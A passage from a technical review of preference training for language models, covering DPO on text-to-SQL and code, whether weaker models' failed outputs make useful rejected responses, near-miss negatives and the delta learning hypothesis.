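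The researchers interpret the rising reward as the student overrating its own answers, but there is a simpler explanation. The average of this reward over the student's own samples is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the student from the reference model, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. A rising average therefore means that the student was still drifting away from the reference model, whether or not its answers were improving.

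After DPO, the share of queries that would not run rose from 2.0% to 19.6% in the query-only version, and the average query grew from 173 to 219 characters. In the version with reasoning, the share fell from 7.6% to 5.1%, and the queries stayed about the same length. In one published failure, an incorrect token had a very high reward even though it never appeared in the training data. DPO had no example that directly favoured this token, so training probably shifted probability to it from other outputs, as in likelihood displacement. The researchers ran DPO for eight passes through the data, which gave such side effects time to build up.

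Reasoning may also help the student find what was wrong. Reference queries in BIRD average 44 tokens and worked solutions average 404, so the solutions have room to state which tables are needed and how they connect. With reasoning, DPO corrected 145 of the student's 634 wrong answers, or 23%, compared with 13% without it. For mistakes in joins, the parts of a query that combine tables, DPO corrected 32% with reasoning and 16% without. The improvement was much smaller for references to tables or columns that do not exist, where the mistake is visible in the query itself.

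The reasoning could come from a weak model, but its quality affected both the gain from DPO and the final score. When Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct wrote the solutions, the 7-billion-parameter student scored 40.9 after SFT and 59.1 after DPO. That gain of 18.2 points is by far the largest in the study, but the student finished only 0.3 points above one trained by SFT on plain queries. DPO mostly repaired the damage from poor SFT data in this case. With solutions from GPT-4o-mini, DPO added 4.5 points and the final score was 61.9.

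*ExCoT*, from the data company Snowflake, found the same pattern in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Without reasoning, the student scored 62.0 on BIRD after SFT and 60.0 after DPO. With detailed reasoning, it scored 58.1 after SFT, 66.3 after DPO on pairs from GPT-4o, and 68.5 after several more rounds on its own outputs. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen student improved similarly, scoring 59.7, 66.2 and 68.3 at the same three stages.

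GPT-4o scored 54.7 on BIRD in this study, below both students after SFT, so it was the weaker model on this task. It supplied both sides of the first set of pairs. The gains of 8.2 and 6.6 points from those pairs are much better evidence than the SENSE results that a weaker source can help a stronger student, at least when the outputs include reasoning. However, the study had no control trained further on the passes. GPT-4o was also a large general model with no training on BIRD's conventions, so its low score probably understates how much a student could learn from its outputs. A model with 1.3 billion parameters might not write reasoning that is as useful.

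### Text-to-SQL in 2026

Current systems score well above the results from 2024 and early 2025. Their scores are usually compared with the 92.96% that data engineers and database students achieved, which BIRD lists on its leaderboard. *Putting Task Expertise into RL Achieves State-of-the-Art Performance on Text-to-SQL* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best leaderboard score from a language model rose from just below 70% in 2024 to 82% in August 2026. General models such as GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra and Claude Fable 5 scored in the mid-80s but were too expensive for heavy use. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train a single model that scored above the human level, with expert-verified training examples and a reward that did not rely only on matching results.

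Systems built for SQL had already overtaken the general models available earlier in the year. The Decoder's *Google Research's Gemini-SQL2 tops text-to-SQL benchmarks by a wide margin* gives 80.04% for Google's system, about 72.8% for GPT-5.5 and 70.9% for Claude Opus 4.6.

Training on execution results has mostly moved from fixed preference pairs to reinforcement learning. In early 2025, *Uncovering the Impact of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Direct Preference Optimization* called online training infeasible for SQL because running so many queries took too much memory and processor time. That judgement was soon outdated, as Snowflake followed ExCoT with Arctic-Text2SQL-R1, a family of models trained with simple rewards for execution accuracy. Its 32-billion-parameter version took first place on BIRD. In May 2026, *Every Step Counts* compared a new training method with four other reinforcement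 learning algorithms but no preference method.

Reinforcement learning did not bring an immediate jump in scores at every model size. *Progress-SQL* (2026) lists BIRD scores of 59.7 and 63.0 for two 7-billion-parameter models from 2025 trained this way. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had reached 61.9 with DPO and reasoning, although differences in starting models and prompts make this only a rough comparison. Later systems score clearly higher. *SERL-SQL* (2026), which uses models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, reports 74.95 on the same development set. Removing its schema grounding, which ties a question to the right tables and columns, lowered the score by 8.5 points, while removing the part that learns from execution results in hindsight lowered it by 3.0.

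Small differences between systems have also become harder to trust. *Developing and Benchmarking Verification Algorithms to Improve Text-to-SQL Generation* (Alrashed, Sukoon and colleagues, 2026) audited BIRD, Spider and a third benchmark, and traced more than two thirds of a leading system's apparent failures to errors in the reference labels. A two-point gain, like those from the weak data in 2024, could partly come from matching the benchmark's errors more often.

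This reinforcement learning is on-policy, meaning the model learns from its own outputs, so its progress doesn't show whether training on a weaker model's failures helps. The best current recipes get more of their gains from correct references and better rewards, and a test of a weaker model's data on a student at the 2026 level would have to start from those recipes.

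## Whose failures, and which failures, help a stronger student

Yang and colleagues did not train a control on the correct queries alone. Cai and colleagues included one in their coding experiments and also compared training on weaker models' failures with training on the student's own. On their main test, weaker models' failures produced the better student at all four sizes they tried. But several other studies favour near misses, which a capable model seems more likely to write than a weak one.

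Part of the disagreement comes from confusing the choice of whose failures to use with the choice of which of those failures to use. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) separates the gap in ability between the models that write the chosen and rejected responses from the gap in quality between the two responses in a single pair. The quality gap can differ greatly between pairs from the same two models. The two choices are therefore separate, although changing the first usually changes the second too.

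### Changing only the rejected response

The students were Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters. Cai and colleagues first ran SFT on 75,752 programming prompts from the KoDCode collection, with GPT-4o answers that had passed unit tests. For DPO, they used another 24,248 prompts, each with a newly written and tested GPT-4o answer as the chosen response. Every rejected program failed at least one test. For a given student, the prompts, chosen responses, starting model and training settings stayed the same, and only the source of the rejected programs changed.

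The student's own failures came from either the Qwen model of the student's size before any of this training, or the student after SFT, which is also the reference model for DPO. The control, *continued SFT*, used the same chosen responses without any failures.

The table gives the percentage of sampled programs that passed their tests, with four samples for each of 5,000 held-out KoDCode problems:

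| Student | After SFT | Continued SFT | DPO, weaker models' failures | DPO, original model's failures | DPO, student's failures after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 55.6 | 56.3 | 57.4–58.5 | 54.6 | 52.7 |
| 14B | 60.2 | 60.9 | 61.6–62.6 | 59.6 | 58.2 |
| 32B | 62.9 | 64.5 | 64.7–65.5 | 63.9 | 63.1 |
| 72B | 65.2 | 65.0 | 66.7–67.5 | 65.9 | 65.1 |

The ranges cover three to six weaker Qwen models per student, or 18 combinations. All 18 beat continued SFT and training on either kind of the student's own failures. The 0.5B model was the best source for the 7B student, and the 7B model was the best source for the 72B student.

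The size of the weaker model mattered little. The 72B student scored 67.3 after training on failures from the 0.5B model and 66.7 after training on failures from the 32B model. Training on failures from Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters also worked better than training on the student's own failures in all nine combinations tested, so the result doesn't depend on both models belonging to the same family.

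Weaker models' failures look more useful than they are when compared only with the student's own. For the 7B student, training on the 0.5B model's failures scored 3.9 points higher than training on the original 7B model's failures. Of that difference, 2.2 points are a gain over continued SFT, and the other 1.7 are the loss, relative to continued SFT, from training on the original model's failures. Training on their own failures left the three smaller students below continued SFT, and left the 7B and 14B students below their scores after the first stage. Compared with continued SFT, training on weaker models' failures added between 0.2 and 2.5 points.

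### How firm the advantage is

The advantage is largest when the student samples its answers at random. These are the 7B student's scores on the same problems under three ways of answering:

| Training of the 7B student | Most probable answer | One random sample | At least one of four samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continued SFT | 59.6 | 56.3 | 70.0 |
| DPO, 0.5B model's failures | 60.5 | 58.5 | 70.5 |
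| DPO, student's failures after SFT | 58.6 | 52.7 | 69.9 |

The gap between the last two rows is 5.8 points for a random sample, 1.9 for the most probable answer and 0.6 when one correct sample out of four is enough. A student trained against its own failures still found a correct program almost as often in four tries, but it became less reliable on any single try. That is roughly what one would expect from penalizing the responses a student favours.

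For the 72B student, weaker models' failures lost their advantage over the student's own failures when the student gave its most probable answer. It scored 68.1 to 68.6 with weaker models' failures, 68.3 and 68.0 with the two kinds of its own failures, and 66.5 with continued SFT. At this size, training on rejected programs therefore improved the most probable answer, but using programs from a weaker model brought no added benefit.

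Results on other coding benchmarks are mixed. Cai and colleagues averaged scores on HumanEval, MBPP and two versions of BigCodeBench, weighting each benchmark by its number of problems. Of the 18 combinations with weaker Qwen models, 14 beat continued SFT, one tied and three scored lower. The 32B student scored 52.8 with the 0.5B model's failures, 53.5 with continued SFT and 55.4 with the 7B model's failures.

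The study reports no repeated training runs or error bars, but a later test comes close to a repeat. Cai and colleagues retrained the 14B student on freshly selected failures from five of the same sources, using 20,136 of the prompts. Each score moved by about half a point or less, and training on weaker models' failures still scored 2.7 to 3.7 points higher than training on the original 14B model's own. The differences among the weaker models could therefore be due to chance, but their lead over the 14B model's own failures probably isn't.

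The pattern is weaker in mathematics, where DeepSeek-R1 wrote the chosen responses. On MATH-500, the 7B student scored 79.2 with continued SFT, 79.6 to 80.2 with weaker models' failures, and 78.7 and 78.2 with its own. The 14B student's best score was 84.6, with failures from a 3B Llama model, compared with 82.1 for continued SFT.

The rule did not hold for the 72B student. Training on either kind of its own failures gave 91.8, and failures from three of the four weaker Qwen models gave slightly less. Only the 32B model's failures did clearly better, at 92.7. AIME scores varied too much to support a conclusion. The 7B student scored 22.9% with failures from the 1.5B model but 11.7% with failures from the 3B model, the same as with continued SFT. That difference is 27 of 240 answers, from four samples on each of 60 problems.

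All these students learned from chosen responses written by a strong teacher. The experiments show that a weaker model can supply good *rejected* responses, but not whether a student would gain as much if its correct answers also came from a weaker model.

### What the mistake itself contributes

A rejected program could help because it contains an instructive mistake, or merely because DPO needs a rejected example to contrast with the preferred one. Cai and colleagues distinguished between these possibilities by damaging the rejected programs in stages. They used one weaker model per student and kept everything else the same.

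In the mildest change, they moved each failed program to a different prompt. In the shop example, a failed query about May's customers might become the rejected response to a question about delivery costs. They renamed the program's main function to suit its new prompt and kept only programs that failed the new tests. Next, they shuffled the tokens of the moved programs, which left the same words and symbols but no working code. Finally, they replaced each program with gibberish of the same length.

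| Student | Continued SFT | Gibberish | Moved and shuffled | Moved to another prompt | Original pairing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 56.3 | 57.4 | 57.9 | 58.6 | 58.5 |
| 14B | 60.9 | 60.9 | 61.7 | 62.0 | 62.6 |
| 32B | 64.5 | 64.5 | 65.2 | 65.3 | 65.5 |
| 72B | 65.0 | 65.2 | 65.7 | 66.4 | 67.5 |

Gibberish added almost nothing for the three larger students, so having something to reject isn't enough for DPO to help. But moved programs, which have nothing to do with the question, kept all of the gain over gibberish for the 7B student, 61% for the 14B, 72% for the 32B and 49% for the 72B. Even shuffled tokens scored 0.5 to 0.7 points above gibberish.

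About half of the benefit, and often more, therefore did not depend on what the weaker model got wrong on a particular problem. This part must come from features that a weaker model's code shares across prompts, such as its vocabulary or typical constructions. Some of it may reflect a difference in style between GPT-4o and the small models rather than correctness. "Learning from mistakes" describes only the other part of the benefit, which was largest for the 72B student.

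### A simplified model of a useful failure

Cai and colleagues analyse these results with a simplified version of DPO, in which the student behaves linearly near its starting point. The argument has five steps:

1. Give every response a fixed list of numbers, φ, called its features. In this case they record how a small change to each of the student's parameters would alter the response's log-probability.
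2. A preference pair moves the student in the direction φ(chosen) − φ(rejected). Whatever the two responses have in common cancels.
3. One direction, u, raises the student's expected success on the task fastest.
4. Give each rejected response a score, k, for how much further it moves the first update along u than a comparison response would. The comparison might be one of the student's own failures. A negative k means that the replacement makes the update worse.
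5. The *transfer mass*, a, is the average size of k, ignoring its sign. The *adverse share*, c, is the fraction of that total that comes from negative scores.

The net benefit is a(1 − 2c), which equals the average of k. For example, if four failures have scores of 3, 1, 1 and −1, their absolute values add up to 6, so a = 6/4 = 1.5. The negative score contributes 1 of the 6, so c = 1/6. The net benefit is 1.5 × (1 − 2/6) = 1.

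From this the researchers derive a lower bound on how much better the student does than it would have done with the comparison responses:

gain ≥ K a(1 − 2c) − E

K grows in proportion to the total length of the training steps, while E, which accounts for the effects the linear approximation omits, grows with the square of that length. If the run is short enough, the K term is larger than E, so any source with a positive net benefit is sure to help. Once the adverse share reaches one half, the bound no longer guarantees a gain.

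The bound cannot say in advance which model's failures will work best. Nobody can observe a or c for a real student, and E is a worst-case allowance that may be larger than the benefit. Its value is in showing what a near miss does and doesn't contribute. Cai and colleagues give the example of a function that should return the largest number in a list. One wrong program returns the smallest. Another returns the largest number or zero, whichever is greater, and so fails only when every number is negative:

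| Program | Output for [−3, −1] | Features | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct: the largest | −1 | (1, 0) | |
| Wrong: the smallest | −3 | (−1, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Wrong: the largest or zero | 0 | (1, 1) | (0, −1) |

The first feature distinguishes largest from smallest, and the second marks the unwanted zero. Rejecting the cruder mistake strengthens the habit of picking the largest number. Rejecting the near miss only discourages the zero, because the near miss and the correct program both pick the largest number. The cruder mistake is therefore more useful for a student that confuses largest with smallest, and the near miss for one that already picks the largest but tends to add a zero. Neither kind of mistake is more useful in general under this model, so the case for using weaker models has to rest on experiments.

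One prediction the researchers could test concerns mixtures. The net benefit of a mixture is the weighted average of its sources' benefits, so performance should rise steadily as a better source replaces a worse one. They trained the 14B student on failures from the original 14B model and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, assigning one or the other to each prompt at random:

| Share from the Llama model | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
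|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing samples (%) | 59.7 | 61.6 | 62.0 | 62.7 | 63.3 |

The score rose at every step, though about half of the gain came from the first quarter. Mixing in a 3B Qwen model's failures instead raised the student's score from 59.6 to 62.6, again without a drop. No mixture beat the weaker model's failures alone, so the student's own failures did not help even as a supplement.

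### How likely the student finds the failure

The shared features in the example suggest why a student's own failures might be poor training data if they are near misses. Cai and colleagues tested this by measuring the average log-probability per token that the reference model gives to each source's failures. Students tended to score higher when trained on failures that were less likely under the reference model, with correlations between likelihood and score from −0.75 to −0.97. However, each student had only five to eight sources, and the correlation mostly reflects the difference between the student's own failures and those of all the weaker models.

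A second test kept the source fixed. Each model wrote eight candidates per prompt, and the researchers picked one with low probability under the 14B student's reference model, one at random and one with high probability. They used only prompts where the three picks passed the same fraction of tests and differed in length by at most 32 tokens. The unlikely programs therefore could not have helped by failing more tests.

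| Source of failures for the 14B student | Less likely | Random | More likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 63.3 | 63.1 | 62.8 |
| 1.5B | 63.1 | 62.4 | 61.9 |
| 3B | 63.1 | 62.9 | 62.7 |
| 7B | 62.1 | 62.1 | 61.5 |
| 14B (original model) | 59.9 | 59.4 | 59.5 |

Training on less likely failures gave better results than training on more likely ones for all five sources, by 0.5 to 1.3 points. Each difference is small for a single run, but all five are in the same direction, which is reasonable evidence that likelihood matters.

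Likelihood cannot explain most of the gap between sources, however. The "less likely" failures from the 14B model and the randomly picked failures from the 3B model had the same average log-probability, −0.363 per token, but the student scored 59.9 with the first and 62.9 with the second. This three-point difference is more than twice the largest effect of selecting by likelihood, so something else about the 14B model's failures makes them poor rejected responses.

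Cai and colleagues tested several other explanations, but none accounted for the result. The original model's failures tend to break the same tests as the trained student's, but this overlap does not predict which source works best. Likelihood displacement doesn't predict it either, since the chosen responses lost more probability with the 3B model's failures than with the student's own, yet the student did better with the 3B model's. Reward calibration, which rebalances the chosen and rejected gradients, did not remove the gap. The finding that weaker models' failures work better is therefore better supported than any explanation for it.

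### The case for near misses

The usual argument for training a student against its own failures is that they are relevant, whereas it might never make another model's mistakes. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) give this reason in *SODA*, as do PLUM's developers. *SODA* sets out the two-stage recipe that Cai and colleagues later adopted, with a strong teacher's responses as chosen and the untrained student's as rejected. The recipe matched or beat the best of the other ways of learning from a teacher in 15 of 16 comparisons, but this is evidence for the recipe as a whole rather than for using own failures in particular. In Cai and colleagues' direct comparison of sources, six of the eight students trained against their own failures scored below continued SFT.

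The argument for near misses is different, because a near miss can come from any model. Lu, Zhu and Yu (2025) give an example in *Hard Negative Sample-Augmented DPO Post-Training for Small Language Models*. John buys four notebooks at $3 each with 10% off and pays with a $20 bill. The rejected solution correctly calculates the discounted price of $10.80, then subtracts the undiscounted $12 from $20 and answers $8.00. Only the last step is wrong, so a student that learns to prefer the correct solution has to detect the error in that step.

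Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, directly compared near misses with other wrong answers. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on questions with correct answers and a second copy on questions with wrong answers, rather than using DPO. To answer a multiple-choice question, they subtracted the second copy's log-likelihood for each option from the first copy's and chose the option with the highest result.

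With Mistral-7B on the ARC science questions, accuracy was 60.0% before training, 66.3% with the first copy alone and 81.2% with both. Most of the improvement, nearly 15 points, came from increasing the number of wrong answers from 64 to 128. Doubling the number of correct answers typically added less than one point. Leaving out the correct answers and using the untrained model as the first copy worked nearly as well. Hamdan and Yuret conclude that the model had already learned the answers before this training, and that the wrong examples helped it tell the correct answers from plausible alternatives.

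They then varied how closely the wrong answers related to the question. For "Which substance is a compound?", a near miss is "salt water", one of the question's own options. An irrelevant answer is "reduce the energy requirements", from another science question, and an unrelated answer is "is playing the piano", from a different benchmark. Near misses worked best and unrelated answers worst, but even the unrelated answers brought accuracy to about 70%.

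This is a large effect, but the test favours near misses. The student has to pick the correct answer from among plausible wrong ones, and the near misses in training are plausible wrong options from the same collection. The second copy may partly learn to recognize how question writers phrase wrong options. The method also has no easy way to generate text, so it cannot show that near misses help a model write better answers.

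Lu and colleagues tested near misses in DPO on students with 1.5 billion parameters. They scored wrong solutions on six kinds of error and chose about 10,000 pairs in which the rejected solution was moderately wrong, with a clear flaw in its logic or structure. The comparison students trained on random pairs of correct and incorrect solutions.

| Student (1.5B) | MATH: before DPO | MATH: random pairs | MATH: near misses | GSM8K: before DPO | GSM8K: random pairs | GSM8K: near misses |
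|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 Instruct | 55.3 | 54.5 | 57.2 | 71.9 | 72.6 | 74.2 |
| The same after SFT on mathematics | 65.2 | 64.1 | 67.1 | 76.3 | 77.1 | 80.1 |
| Qwen2.5 Math Instruct | 76.2 | 75.3 | 77.7 | 83.4 | 84.0 | 86.2 |

Near misses gave better results in every comparison, by 1.6 to 3.0 points. These are averages over three to five training runs that varied by less than a point, so they are steadier than most results in this area. However, besides changing the rejected responses, the experiment used the same filter to remove some correct solutions and gave certain pairs more weight in the loss. It also had no continued-SFT control, so some of the gain may come from the quality of the chosen solutions.

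### Failures trained to look right

Di, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to write convincing wrong answers, using reinforcement learning with an inverted reward. A well-formatted wrong answer earned 1 point, plus up to half a point from a reward model that rates solution quality and up to half a point from a language model that judges the reasoning. A well-formatted correct answer earned at most half a point, and any badly formatted answer lost a point.

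The students were two Qwen models and one Llama model that had already gone through ordinary reinforcement learning on mathematics. For DPO, the chosen responses were each student's own correct answers. The rejected responses came from one of three sources: ordinary sampling, keeping only the wrong answers; a model rewarded only by a language-model judge; or the model with the full inverted reward. The table gives averages over seven benchmarks. The published averages are lower because they divide the sum of the seven scores by eight, but the order is the same.

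| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning alone | 45.1 | 36.7 | 28.0 |
| Then DPO, ordinary wrong answers | 44.4 | 32.3 | 27.4 |
| Then DPO, answers trained on a judge alone | 44.2 | 36.6 | 25.7 |
| Then DPO, answers trained on the full reward | 45.6 | 37.4 | 28.3 |

Only the last source improved on reinforcement learning for all three students. The improvements were only 0.5, 0.6 and 0.3 points, and Di and colleagues report no repeated runs. Their headline average improvement of 2.03% is larger than these scores support. The 7B student's gain comes mostly from ARC, where its score rose from 85.7 to 90.4, and AIME 2024, where its score rose by the equivalent of about one problem. The same student lost 3.5 points on GPQA.

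Ordinary wrong answers hurt the students more than plausible ones helped, and the harm may have a different cause from the gain. The 3B student's GPQA score fell from 32.3 to 21.2 and the Llama student's from 30.8 to 21.2. Guessing among four options would give about 25, so these scores suggest that DPO damaged the students in some general way, perhaps by disturbing how they format answers. Di and colleagues used a learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, 20 times as high as Cai and colleagues'. With a lower rate, the difference between the sources might have been smaller.

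The researchers scored the trained model's wrong answers with the reward model to show that they were plausible. These answers scored much closer to correct solutions than ordinary wrong answers did. But the model had been trained to score well on this same reward model, so high scores were to be expected. The researchers also classified the errors, which was more informative. Ordinary wrong answers mostly contained faulty reasoning, while the trained model's mostly relied on a false fact or theorem in an otherwise orderly solution.

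It also matters that the rejected answers are checked to be wrong. Di and colleagues ran DPO on a 7B model with no earlier reinforcement learning. Its average on the mathematics benchmarks rose from 33.3 to 34.5 when the rejected answers had to be wrong, but fell to 27.0 without that requirement. When the rejected responses include correct answers, the harm can evidently outweigh the benefit of including wrong ones.

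### Can both findings hold?

Hamdan and Yuret's result conflicts with Cai and colleagues' less than it first appears to. Hamdan and Yuret compared near misses, which are wrong answers to the right question, with answers to other questions and with unrelated text. Cai and colleagues' series similarly runs from the original pairing to moved programs to gibberish. In both studies, rejected text is generally less useful the further it is from the task. The trend reverses in Cai and colleagues' experiments when the rejected text is the model's own failures, which Hamdan and Yuret did not test. The best rejected response may be one that is close enough to the task to be relevant but different enough from the student's usual output to provide contrast.

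The loss also matters. Hamdan and Yuret train separate copies of the model on right and wrong answers, so training on a near miss cannot affect the copy trained on right answers. DPO trains a single set of parameters, so likelihood displacement can occur. That would make near misses safer for a model that scores answers than for one that writes them. But it doesn't explain the results of Lu and colleagues or Di and colleagues, who used DPO.

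A loss that limits the penalty might make better use of difficult failures. In Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization*, the student's log-probability for a response y should match a fixed target,

log π_ref(y|x) + r/β − log Z(x),

where r is the checker's reward and Z(x) is an average that the researchers estimate from the reference model's own answers to the same prompt. For a wrong answer with r = 0, the target is the reference log-probability minus log Z(x). Once the student reaches that level the penalty stops, unlike DPO's.

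Cheng and colleagues trained students of 1.7 and 8 billion parameters on right and wrong solutions from a 32-billion-parameter model. Averaged over four mathematics benchmarks, the smaller student scored 36.8 with SFT on the right solutions, 37.0 with DPO and 38.3 with the new loss. The larger student scored 61.5, 61.9 and 62.7. Five training runs gave nearly identical averages. The new method also trained on the reference model's own answers, so the loss may not account for the whole difference. With DPO, failures from a model much stronger than the student added less than half a point over SFT.

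The student's earlier training is another possible explanation. A student that has gone through reinforcement learning may no longer make obvious mistakes, leaving only subtle ones worth penalizing. This description fits Di and colleagues' students but not Cai and colleagues'. However, Lu and colleagues' students had no such training in that study and did better with near misses. Di and colleagues' plausible answers also helped a 7B model that had not gone through reinforcement learning, although they did not try ordinary wrong answers on it. Earlier reinforcement learning may strengthen the case for near misses, but near misses can help without it.

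The two sides most plausibly disagree because they measure closeness differently. For Di and colleagues, a wrong answer is close if it looks convincing to a judge, while for Cai and colleagues it is close if the student itself would be likely to write it. A convincing answer can be one the student would rarely write, such as an orderly proof that relies on a theorem the student wouldn't have used. Lu and colleagues' method fits this explanation, since it selects near misses but gives extra weight to those to which the student assigns low probability. In Cai and colleagues' selection experiment, too, less likely failures did better even though they passed just as many tests.

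However, the moved and shuffled programs would not convince any judge, yet training on them still gave a good part of the benefit. So a rejected response does not have to be plausible to help, though plausibility might add something. One could test this by rating the same failures both for how convincing they are and for how likely the student is to write them, then training a separate student on each combination. None of these studies did this.

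The near-miss studies also provide little evidence about mistakes from weaker models. Di and colleagues used wrong answers from a 7B model to train students of 3B to 8B parameters, and Lu and colleagues used solutions from a 7B model to train 1.5B students. Only Cai and colleagues took failures from models far smaller than the student, and their test of likelihood suggests that selecting among those failures brings a further, smaller gain.

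### When the chosen response changes too

Many comparisons of on-policy and off-policy data change both the preferred and the rejected response at once. In *SIMPLEMIX*, for example, Li and Khashabi (2025) trained two 8-billion-parameter Llama-based models with DPO on chat prompts. They took the on-policy pairs from the student and the off-policy pairs from a collection of other models. They used a reward model, rather than a checker, to pick the better response in each pair.

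On-policy pairs raised one student's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo more than off-policy pairs did on mathematics and coding prompts, by 5.7 and 7.0 points. They did worse on creative writing and personal recommendations, by 2.9 and 3.3 points. The coding result seems to contradict Cai and colleagues, but the gain may have come from the student's own *chosen* responses rather than its rejected ones. Li and Khashabi also judged answers by preference instead of running the code.

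Nechnech and colleagues ran a similar comparison with unit tests. They trained a 6.7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model either on its own programs or on those of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, using the same problems and tests. With KTO, switching from its own programs to Qwen's lowered the student's score from 12.2% to 11.5% on the hard subset of BigCodeBench, a difference of one problem out of 148, and from 12.7% to 11.2% on LiveCodeBench. It slightly raised the score on the easier HumanEval. This is the closest test for code of taking both passes and failures from a weaker model. The student did better on hard problems with its own programs, but the passes and failures changed together, so the harm may have come from imitating the weaker model's passes.

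These results are consistent with Cai and colleagues' results if chosen and rejected responses have different requirements. The student learns to imitate the chosen response, so that response should be good and within the student's reach, while the rejected response only has to provide a useful contrast, which a weaker model can do. Li and Khashabi found some support for the requirement on chosen responses when they filtered the off-policy pairs. Keeping the pairs with the highest total reward generally worked better than keeping the pairs to which the student assigned the highest probability, those with the largest gap in reward, or those with the least similar responses.

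The best source may also depend on the student. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) reports that on-policy data was three times as effective as fixed data for a Llama-3 model but only 0.4 times as effective for Zephyr. It attributes this to preference training having an early stage, when a model benefits from varied responses, and a later one, when it benefits from good ones. If so, a weaker model's output would be most useful early on, as a source of variety.

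For chat, mixing the sources worked better than using either alone. Li and Khashabi's two students won 29.4% and 20.6% of comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo when half of the data came from each source, compared with 27.9% and 15.2% for the better single source. Asking the student for more varied answers, or sampling at a higher temperature, did not have the same effect, because the extra variety came with lower quality. Cai and colleagues found no such benefit from mixing when they held the chosen responses fixed and varied only the failures. The advantage of a mixture may therefore come from a wider range of good answers to imitate, which a weaker model's failures cannot supply.

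## Pairs labelled without a checker

Cai and colleagues found that a weaker model's failed programs kept much of their benefit even when they were reassigned to unrelated problems. If the particular mistake matters so little, the pass/fail label may matter less than it seems. Geng and colleagues went further and built pairs without checking any response.

### Weak answers as the better half of a pair

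Their first experiment used UltraFeedback, a collection of chat responses that a language model had ranked. Geng and colleagues removed the responses of every model that people rated close to or above Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They then trained two Llama students, either by SFT on the chosen responses or by DPO on the pairs. The table gives average scores on eight benchmarks:

| Student | Before | SFT on chosen responses | DPO on the pairs |
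|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |

Training the 8B student to imitate the chosen responses lowered its score by 7.8 points, while training it to prefer them to worse responses raised its score by 0.6. Geng and colleagues explain this with the *delta learning hypothesis*, which is that a student can learn from the difference in quality between two responses even when both are below its own level.

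In a toy experiment that isolates the effect, DPO taught the 3B student the direction of the difference between paired answers but not how far to move. Before this training, the student wrote an average of 5.9 bold section headings per answer. SFT on answers with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. DPO that preferred three headings to two raised it to 81.1, and the student turned nearly every word into a heading. Reversing the preference lowered the average to 1.1, and pairs with three headings on both sides left it nearly unchanged at 6.1.

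A more realistic control used the 8B student's own answers to 50,000 prompts as the chosen responses and the 3B model's answers as the rejected ones. The student's average rose from 63.9 to 64.3. With the labels reversed, it fell to 63.2. SFT on the student's own answers gave 62.7, so the gain did not come from simply training on them. The differences are small, but training on the pairs helped only when the student's answers were the chosen ones.

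### Matching data from much stronger models

Geng and colleagues then tried the idea at full scale on Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an openly released student. They kept the prompts of the original Tülu 3 recipe, about 265,000 after the removal of duplicates, but replaced its large models and GPT-4o ratings with size-ranked pairs from small models:

| Training data | Average on 11 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None (Tülu-3-8B-SFT) | 57.2 |
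| Qwen2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 61.1 |
| Qwen2.5 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 pairs | 63.0 |

The best pairs matched the original Tülu 3 data. On another student, OLMo-2-7B-SFT, they matched that student's original data too, 55.0 against 54.8.

The "weak" 3B Qwen model averaged 57.5, about the same as the student, but scored 63.1 on MATH against the student's 31.2. It outscored the student on seven of the 11 benchmarks, and those seven account for about 85% of the total gain. The pairs may therefore have passed on some skills the student lacked. But imitation cannot explain the whole gain, because the student finished at 83.4 on GSM8K and 36.1 on AlpacaEval 2, a test of chat responses, while the 3B model scored 77.7 and 17.8. Training on the Llama pairs also raised the GSM8K score from 76.0 to 81.5, although the chosen model scored 75.7.

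Geng and colleagues tested how large the difference in quality must be by training the same student on each of the 21 pairings of seven Qwen models, from 0.5B to 72B. GPT-4o rated a sample of each model's responses from 1 to 5. The student's performance rose with the average rating gap between chosen and rejected responses up to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. The original Tülu 3 data fitted the same curve.

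The quality of the chosen responses mattered less. Once they were about as good as the student's own, better ones added little. Training on pairs whose chosen responses came from the 1.5B model helped less than the pairs' gap predicted, probably because that model was much weaker than the student.

Two pairings, 72B over 32B and 72B over 14B, harmed the student even though they were ranked correctly. The log-probabilities of both responses fell during training, as in likelihood displacement. Geng and colleagues suspect that when both responses are much better than the student's own, DPO mainly teaches the student to avoid good behaviour.

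They also tested the ranking rule by having GPT-4o relabel the best pairs. GPT-4o's labels matched the size rule's on 80.5% of them. Training on GPT-4o's labels gave 62.9, compared with 63.4 for the size labels, so changing about a fifth of the labels made little difference. GPT-4o is not a checker, and it may have favoured longer answers, which AlpacaEval 2 penalizes.

### Why the difference can point the right way

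Geng and colleagues prove a version of their hypothesis for logistic regression, a classifier that multiplies each input number by a weight and answers yes or no according to the sign of the total. A student and two teachers each have their own weights, and an ideal set of weights classifies everything correctly. With the normally distributed inputs in their setup, a model's accuracy depends only on the angle between its weights and the ideal ones. An angle of 0° means 100% accuracy, and 90° means 50%.

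Training favours the chosen teacher's answer over the rejected teacher's. When the teachers agree, the two halves of the update cancel, so the student learns only from inputs where they disagree. Averaged over all inputs, the update moves the student's weights in the direction of the chosen teacher's weight vector minus the rejected teacher's, with both vectors scaled to length 1.

A two-weight example shows why this can work. Let the first weight measure agreement with the ideal and the second measure error:

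| | Agreement | Error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
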